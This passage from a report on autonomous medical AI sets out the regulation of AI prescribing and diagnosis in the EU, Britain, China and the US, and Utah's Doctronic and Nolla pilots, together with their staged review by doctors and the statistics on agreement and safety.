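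Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require anyone to approve each output. The medical director described earlier, who controls a prescribing system without signing each renewal, might therefore meet this requirement. Data protection law also limits autonomous systems. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means, with exceptions that include explicit consent.

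The requirement to watch for automation bias is hard to satisfy. In the Pakistani experiment, flawed AI advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had received AI training. A hospital that only warns its staff about this bias has little reason to think its oversight works, and would learn more from test cases with planted errors.

Hospitals have time to prepare, because the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices will not apply until 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but amendments proposed in November 2025 and agreed in 2026 delayed it by a year. Some uses that the Act lists separately, such as software for triaging emergency patients, must comply from 2 December 2027. The device regulation has applied since 2021.

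In December 2025 the European Commission proposed easing the medical device rules, including the classification of some software. The proposal would apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to medical devices mainly through future device legislation, so the human oversight requirements in Article 14 might apply to hospitals in a different form.

### Britain and China limit who may prescribe

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software, but the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 set out who may prescribe. They list the professions whose members can write a valid prescription, including doctors, dentists and appropriately qualified nurses and pharmacists. Software is not on the list, so even a very accurate system could prepare a prescription but not issue one.

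The MHRA runs a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, where developers test new kinds of medical AI under supervision. Testing there can produce evidence about a product but does not authorise it to prescribe. The list of prescribers can change, however. Britain gave nurses and pharmacists much broader prescribing powers in 2006 after deciding that suitable training could make this safe. Adding software would be a bigger step because a nurse, unlike software, can be called to explain a decision and holds a registration that a regulator can remove.

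China's national rules for online medical care, issued in 2022, explicitly forbid AI software from replacing a doctor in diagnosis and treatment, though it can still assist the doctor. The rules also ban automatic prescriptions by AI and require the treating doctor to issue each prescription.

Neither country's limit depends on an error rate, so a system that halved prescribing errors still could not prescribe. The British rules leave room for future change without singling out AI, while the Chinese rules make the prohibition clear to companies that might otherwise claim a doctor's automatic signature is a decision.

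### Can software hold a licence to practise?

In the United States, the states license clinicians, and several have begun to use their licensing laws to limit AI. California bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence, and Oregon bars them from using nursing titles. These laws protect patients from deception, but a chatbot that complies could still give dangerous advice.

A 2025 Illinois law limits what AI can do in therapy. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work, but it may not make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

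The Illinois law appears to conflict directly with Limbic's voice agent, Unpacked, which conducts therapy by speaking to patients under a clinician's oversight. The FDA has agreed to let Unpacked reach patients, but its decision not to enforce its own rules does not override a state's rules on therapy. Limbic could therefore have federal permission to gather evidence that Unpacked works and still be unable to offer it in Illinois.

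H.R. 238, the bill in Congress mentioned earlier, would instead let AI prescribe a drug, but only if the state authorised it to prescribe that drug and the FDA cleared, approved or otherwise authorised the software. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Professional bodies mostly begin with the clinician's duties. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license and discipline doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI. The American Medical Association's 2023 principles called for human intervention at specified points in clinical decisions, with earlier intervention when the potential harm is greater.

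The AMA's October 2026 framework for AI agents is more flexible. It lets an agent gain clinical authority through evidence, much as a trainee surgeon gains independence in a hospital. For example, summarising records accurately would not qualify an agent to prescribe, but renewing prescriptions safely under supervision might qualify it to renew them with less supervision.

The approach has a clear advantage over a permanent ban because it gives developers a reason to run the missing trials. But even with that evidence, someone must still judge how much risk is acceptable, and the AMA represents the profession whose work the software might take over. Physicians should help set the tests, but an independent body should decide whether a product has passed.

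### Who would oversee a product that practises medicine?

The FDA and a state medical board examine different things and have different powers:

| | FDA | State medical board |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to it | The manufacturer | The individual doctor |
| What it examines first | Evidence that the product suits a stated use | Education, exams and supervised training |
| What it permits | Sale for that use | Practice across the profession |
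| What it can do after harm | Seek a recall or withdraw authorisation | Investigate complaints, require retraining, suspend or revoke a licence |

Ordinarily, the FDA and medical boards cover different parts of the same problem. The FDA checks the infusion pump, and the board deals with a doctor who uses it recklessly. Congress has told the FDA not to interfere with a practitioner's decision to use a legally marketed device on a patient. If software makes that decision, the FDA may regard the decision as medical practice, while the board may regard the software as a product it has no power to discipline.

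RAPS reports that members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI disagreed over whether accountability was the agency's concern at all or belonged to manufacturers and health systems. The Reason opinion article *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) says that the FDA has not acted against Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions, largely because the agency does not regulate the practice of medicine.

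The FDA's discussion paper gives prescribing a medication as an example of what an action-taking device function might do. Software that does a doctor's work can therefore still be a medical device, but approval as a device would not determine whether a state allows it to practise medicine.

H.R. 238's requirement for both FDA and state authorization is a reasonable starting point. The FDA has the staff and legal powers to examine software that works the same way in every state, and having fifty medical boards repeat those tests would be wasteful. States are better placed to decide which tasks need a clinician, because they already decide what doctors, nurses and pharmacists may each do.

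Someone would still have to deal with complaints, so a state could require the clinic or company running the software to hold a permit, name a responsible medical director, report serious errors and give patients a person to contact. If the operator ignored a pattern of dangerous renewals, the state could suspend its permit. States already license organisations such as hospitals and pharmacies, so they could hold the operator accountable without treating the software as a licensed professional.

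Software updates pose the hardest practical problem. Suppose a state permits a system to renew ACE inhibitors without a clinician's approval, based on a trial of version 3. The developer then releases version 4 under a plan the FDA has accepted. The FDA may not require a new application, but the state's evidence is about a version that patients no longer use. The permit would need to specify which changes require notice, which require clinicians to resume approving renewals before they are issued, and who pays for that work.

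## Where does AI already act without a clinician approving each decision?

Medical software already diagnoses diabetic eye disease, adjusts insulin doses and reports normal chest X-rays without a clinician approving each decision. These are the best-established examples, and they are older than ChatGPT. Utah has since begun testing AI that renews prescriptions and, in one pilot, starts them. In the published results of the main pilot, however, a doctor still reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

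### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices a problem, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do the examination. A staff member photographs the retinas, and the software gives a result without a doctor reading the photographs first. Either the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or they do not and should return in 12 months.

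Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested IDx-DR at ten US primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal disease. An independent reading centre judged each case from more detailed images for comparison. The minimum standards, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software reached 87.2% and 90.7%. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018.

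If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, software with those rates finds 87 of them, misses 13 and refers 84 people who do not have it. An unnecessary referral means an extra appointment. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually advances slowly, and the next yearly test may find it if the patient comes back.

In a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI eye examination completed it, while 22% of those referred to a specialist in the usual way completed theirs. The trial did not measure whether the AI examination helped preserve sight.

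The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no diagnosed retinopathy, and the software does not look for glaucoma or other eye diseases that a specialist might notice. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it as instructed, and carries malpractice insurance. The company can estimate its liability risk because the task is fixed and a trial has measured the software's error rate. Clinics remain responsible for taking usable photographs and following up referrals.

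### Insulin every five minutes

Automated insulin delivery systems adjust doses for people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin and must inject it or wear a pump. A sensor under the skin typically measures glucose every five minutes, and an algorithm then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin from the pump. The algorithm can make up to 288 decisions a day, far too many for a clinician to approve. Too much insulin can make a person lose consciousness, so a dosing error is more immediately dangerous than an error in eye screening.

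The FDA approved the first automated insulin delivery system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Many of these systems use control equations instead of a model that learned from data, so some people would not call them AI. They still show that regulators will let software give a dangerous drug without a clinician approving each dose.

In one randomised trial, published in 2019, 168 people aged 14 or over used either Tandem's Control-IQ system or a pump and sensor without the automation. Over six months, the share of the day spent within the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with automation and remained at 59% without it. Nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

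Most systems need the user to enter meals, and they sound an alarm or return to preset doses if the sensor fails. A clinician chooses the initial settings and reviews the data every few months. The manufacturer is responsible for defects and the clinician for careless settings or training, but the patient does much of the daily supervision.

Automated insulin pumps can also harm patients through faults that a review of the algorithm's dosing decisions would not reveal. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its phone app because the app could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The company had received 224 reports of injury.

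### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the European CE mark in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray as normal only when it rules out abnormalities with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Oxipit introduces it in stages: a test on the hospital's past images, then a period in which radiologists check its reports, and finally reporting without that check.

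Louis Plesner and colleagues in Denmark tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones. It would have reported 130 X-rays by itself, of which ten, or about one in 13, were abnormal. One of the ten showed a critical finding. Radiologists had missed a much larger share of the abnormal X-rays in their original, routine reports.

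The study used stored images, and no patient's care depended on the result. It suggests that ChestLink would reduce workload only modestly, since it would have taken over about 8% of the X-rays. The reduction would probably be larger at clinics with healthier patients.

A CE mark allows a company to sell the product, but national rules determine whether a hospital may issue a report that no doctor has read. A hospital that issues such a report is accountable to the patient for its decision to rely on the software, and the manufacturer is accountable for defects.

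### What Utah agreed to test

Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox. The office can suspend specific state rules for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the relevant profession agrees. Its first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot answers health questions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the programme as the first state-approved one in the US to let AI legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

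Doctronic's AI system can renew prescriptions in Utah under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It can renew the same drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the case to a doctor, but it cannot change the dose or start a new drug. Each renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

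The original list had 192 drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It ranges from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban and includes statins, antidepressants, asthma inhalers and contraceptives, but excludes controlled substances and injections. The blood-pressure drug benazepril, an ACE inhibitor, is on the list, so the renewal used as an example from the start of this report is now a real case.

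The agreement replaces prior approval with later review, and then with a sample audit:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later changed the condition for leaving phase 1. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, many safe vitamin renewals could have helped end the prior approval requirement for apixaban.

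Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after launch. The article describes phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase. Doctronic was therefore still operating at L2, even though many reports called it autonomous. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the office had to make a new decision for it to continue after that.

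### The first five months

The state published results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations. For every 100 requests, that gives:

| The AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
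|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Escalate (28) | 19 | 9, because the doctor thought the AI was too cautious |

"Agreed" means the doctor considered a renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor could disagree without finding the prescription dangerous, for example because they wanted a recent blood test.

The blog post *If it looks like a press release* criticizes the state's data sheet for giving percentages without the number of cases behind them. Their precision depends on that number. If doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With 1,000 renewals, the margin would be under two points.

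A second doctor looked at the cases in which the first wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. But nobody appears to have sought a second opinion on the 91% that the first doctor approved. If so, the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

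About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and rated the risk in the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. The office planned to measure most benefits in later phases, so it did not yet have robust evidence of them. Outside security testers found weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

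### The licensing board and the state disagree

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

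In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal. They also noted that the board is advisory, and invited it to examine the data and help assess future proposals.

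The reply is persuasive about phase 1 but does not fully answer the board, which objected to what the system was designed to do later. Requiring prior approval in phase 1 cannot justify later phases that remove it. Doctronic's proposal had promised to share its results with the medical board, so it is hard to see why officials did not consult the board before the launch. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

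### Can software renew a drug without the patient's records?

Critics also objected that Doctronic did not have full access to patients' health records. A dispensing record shows that a patient collected a drug, but not that a kidney test last month was abnormal or that a specialist told the patient to stop taking it. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) considered three responses:

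- require either the patient's record or a free telehealth visit before the AI can issue a renewal
- recommend both to the patient, and record the reason if the patient declines
- leave the pilot unchanged

The office chose the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot was meant to help, because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also noted that other prescribers often work with limited information. For example, covering doctors approve refill requests in batches, and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without reaching the prescriber.

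These comparisons are fair only up to a point, as the office admits. A pharmacist sees the patient and may know them, and an emergency refill is usually a stopgap. The memorandum acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats.

Two of the office's other reasons are weaker. It says the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the same memorandum proposes blood tests for people taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory values for those on blood thinners. Doctors also normally monitor potassium and kidney function in patients taking benazepril. The office also relies on the doctors' review in phase 1, but records will matter more once that review ends.

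The memorandum tightens the rules for riskier drugs. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. These patients would also see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year. For prednisone, a steroid, the memorandum proposes a visit at day 60 and then every quarter. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

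### Who answers for a bad renewal?

In its terms of service, Doctronic said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected that the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that normally leads to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The office now says in its FAQ that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must insure themselves or buy cover for AI-related risks.

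Each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, which the state presents as a guarantee of accountability. But under the signed agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. It is reasonable not to punish doctors for decisions they never saw, but this means the name on the prescription protects patients less than they may assume. Although patients can still sue, the licensing system gives the doctor little reason to examine how the software works.

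In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not settled whether the company carries the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Mello had assessed the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. According to Stanford's summary, the pilot has meaningful safeguards, including automatic escalation and a ban on using patient data for other purposes. Mello objected that little evidence existed before launch and that the state had not planned an independent evaluation, though it has since begun one. She also warned that patients could miss useful doctor visits, because an expiring prescription often prompts a visit at which the doctor checks for other problems.

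The evidence before launch was thin. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results are limited evidence for renewal decisions, because diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner for another 90 days.

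### Federal law may still forbid it

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh raised two questions about federal law in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, one of which is whether the software is a medical device. Public Citizen quotes them as saying that it "should probably be considered a device". It does not appear to have gone through FDA review.

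The other question is whether software can authorise a refill. Federal law requires authorisation from a practitioner "licensed by law". Gerke reads this to mean a human clinician, and says in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that Utah's pilot might be breaking the law. H.R. 238, discussed earlier, would remove this obstacle. The objection is much weaker while a doctor approves each renewal, as in phase 1.

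Gerke and colleagues also doubt that trouble renewing prescriptions is the main reason people stop taking their medicine. Cost, side effects and complicated regimens matter, and software that reissues the same prescription solves none of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Even if he is right, the pilot still has to show that its users take their medicine more regularly.

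The FDA has not intervened. In January it declined to comment and said the matter fell outside its remit, according to Becker's. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging innovation. That position is hard to reconcile with its August discussion paper, which gives prescribing as an example of what a device might do.

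### From renewing a drug to starting one

In October 2026, Utah added three AI pilots covering first prescriptions for acne, more prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

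Nolla Health's acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses the condition and chooses the treatment. It can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. It may not prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause serious birth defects.

| Stage | Doctors' review | Condition for moving on |
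|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent doctors approve every prescription beforehand | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions each week, after the AI has issued them | State approval |
| 3 | Doctors audit at least 10% each month, plus every reported harm or disagreement | Not applicable |

A severe adverse event at any stage returns the pilot to full review by doctors. This design is stronger than the one in Doctronic's original agreement, which lists how well the AI agrees with doctors as a measure but sets no pass mark.

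The Utah Office of AI Policy sets stricter thresholds for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. It requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. A higher standard makes sense because an error could mean overlooking suicidal thoughts. Doctronic's 91% is below both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds, though the companies may define agreement differently.

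The requirement of "no missed exclusions" may be a weaker test than it seems. Suppose 300 people use the acne service and 15 of them are pregnant or otherwise excluded. Even if the AI stops all 15, that is too few people to rule out a true miss rate as high as 18%. The state could test this much better by running the software on several hundred simulated patients who should be refused.

### What can agreement with doctors prove?

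A high agreement rate can hide poor performance on the cases that matter. In Doctronic's results, doctors would have renewed about 74 of every 100 requests immediately. They agreed with the AI's decision to renew 66 and thought it need not have escalated another nine (figures are rounded). Software that approved every request without asking any questions would therefore have agreed with the doctors about 74% of the time, compared with about 85% for Doctronic across both renewals and escalations.

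The same figures give an estimate of sensitivity. Doctors wanted to hold back about 26 requests in every 100. The AI escalated 19 of those and recommended renewal for more than six, so it caught about three-quarters. If the second doctor's opinion overrules the first, the AI caught about nine in ten. Either figure is a better guide to safety than 91%, because the point of checking renewals is to find the patients who should not have one.

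Agreement also cannot reveal an error that the doctor shares. Reviewers worked from information the AI gathered, so if it never asked about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor might not suspect it. And if busy doctors approve refills with little thought, as the state's memorandum suggests they often do, software can closely match their decisions without being safe.

In a better test, independent doctors would read the full medical record and speak to a sample of patients before seeing the AI's decision. This would measure whether a renewal was right, but it would cost far more per case.

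### How many safe patients are enough?

For rare harms, the reasoning applied earlier to AMIE's 100 conversations works here too. Setting the chance of seeing no serious harm among n patients to 5% gives the highest rate that the results have not ruled out:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Patients, none seriously harmed | Upper 95% limit | Possible harms per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
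| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row matches the length of Doctronic's original phase 1, and the third matches phases 1 and 2 together. Seeing no harm in 1,250 patients would be good news, but the true rate of harm could still be high enough to injure hundreds of people in a national service.

Even these limits hold only if every injury is reported. If half go unreported, each limit doubles. Doctronic must report harms it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who bleeds at home and goes to a hospital may never tell the company. Linking the pilot to hospital and death records would help find such cases.

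As in the earlier trials, a clinician could still stop mistakes in phase 1, so the state also has to count the harmful renewals that doctors stopped.

Some patients will also come to harm whatever the software does. About 2% of people taking apixaban for an irregular heartbeat have a major bleed each year. Among 250 such patients renewing a 90-day prescription, one or two would be expected to have a major bleed even if every decision was correct. Without a comparison group, Utah can't tell whether three bleeds happened by chance or because the software made mistakes. Its phases resemble the staged trial outlined earlier, except that they end with an audit instead of a randomised comparison.

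### What the permitted cases have in common

All these systems have a narrow range of decisions, and each has some way of handling cases outside it:

| System | What it may decide | What happens outside its limits | Evidence before unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Refer, or retest in a year | Clinic retakes the photographs or refers | Trial with pass marks set in advance |
| Automated insulin | Amount of one drug, within limits | Alarm, or preset doses | Clinical trials |
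| ChestLink | Report as normal, or not | Radiologist reads the X-ray | Tests on past images, then supervised use |
| Doctronic | Renew the same drug and dose, or not | Doctor takes over | Review by doctors, still under way at the last report |
| Nolla | A few skin treatments for adults | Refusal, or a doctor takes over | Review by two doctors, just beginning |

Automated insulin dosing is acceptable even though insulin can kill, because the sensor shows the effect of a dose within minutes or hours and the software can adjust later doses. IDx-DR gets slower feedback, but diabetic retinopathy usually allows time for another test. Doctronic's blood thinners have neither advantage, since a patient may feel well until bleeding starts and the system doesn't measure the danger in the meantime. On this reasoning, vitamin D and many allergy drugs could reach phase 3 long before a blood thinner such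 as apixaban.

These systems also need clinicians to take the cases they hand off. ChestLink depends on radiologists for more than nine in ten X-rays, and Doctronic referred more than a quarter of its cases to doctors. Such systems can reduce the need for clinicians, but most of them could not run safely in a region that has no clinicians.

A US government programme called ADVOCATE will test whether AI can autonomously handle a much wider task, managing cardiovascular disease. The programme, launched by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), aims to develop an AI agent that can care for patients around the clock, including by adjusting their medicines, and receive FDA authorisation. A second AI agent would supervise the first.

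If a patient with heart failure gains two kilograms in three days, the extra weight is probably fluid, and a higher dose of a diuretic may remove it. But the diuretic can strain the kidneys and lower potassium levels, while the patient's ACE inhibitor may raise them. An AI agent would have to choose the dose, arrange a blood test, notice if the patient became too breathless to wait for the result, and change the plan if the patient no longer wanted aggressive treatment. No short list of exclusions could cover all of that. Adding a supervising agent may not solve the problem either, because two models can miss the same things.

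ADVOCATE has one advantage over Utah's pilots: bad outcomes in heart failure are common. Suppose 20% of patients under ordinary care return to hospital within a few months, and the AI lowers this to 17%. Detecting that difference would take about 2,600 patients in each group, by the formula used for the blood-pressure trial. A randomised trial of that size is quite feasible, and could produce better evidence on managing heart failure than Utah has so far on renewing prescriptions.
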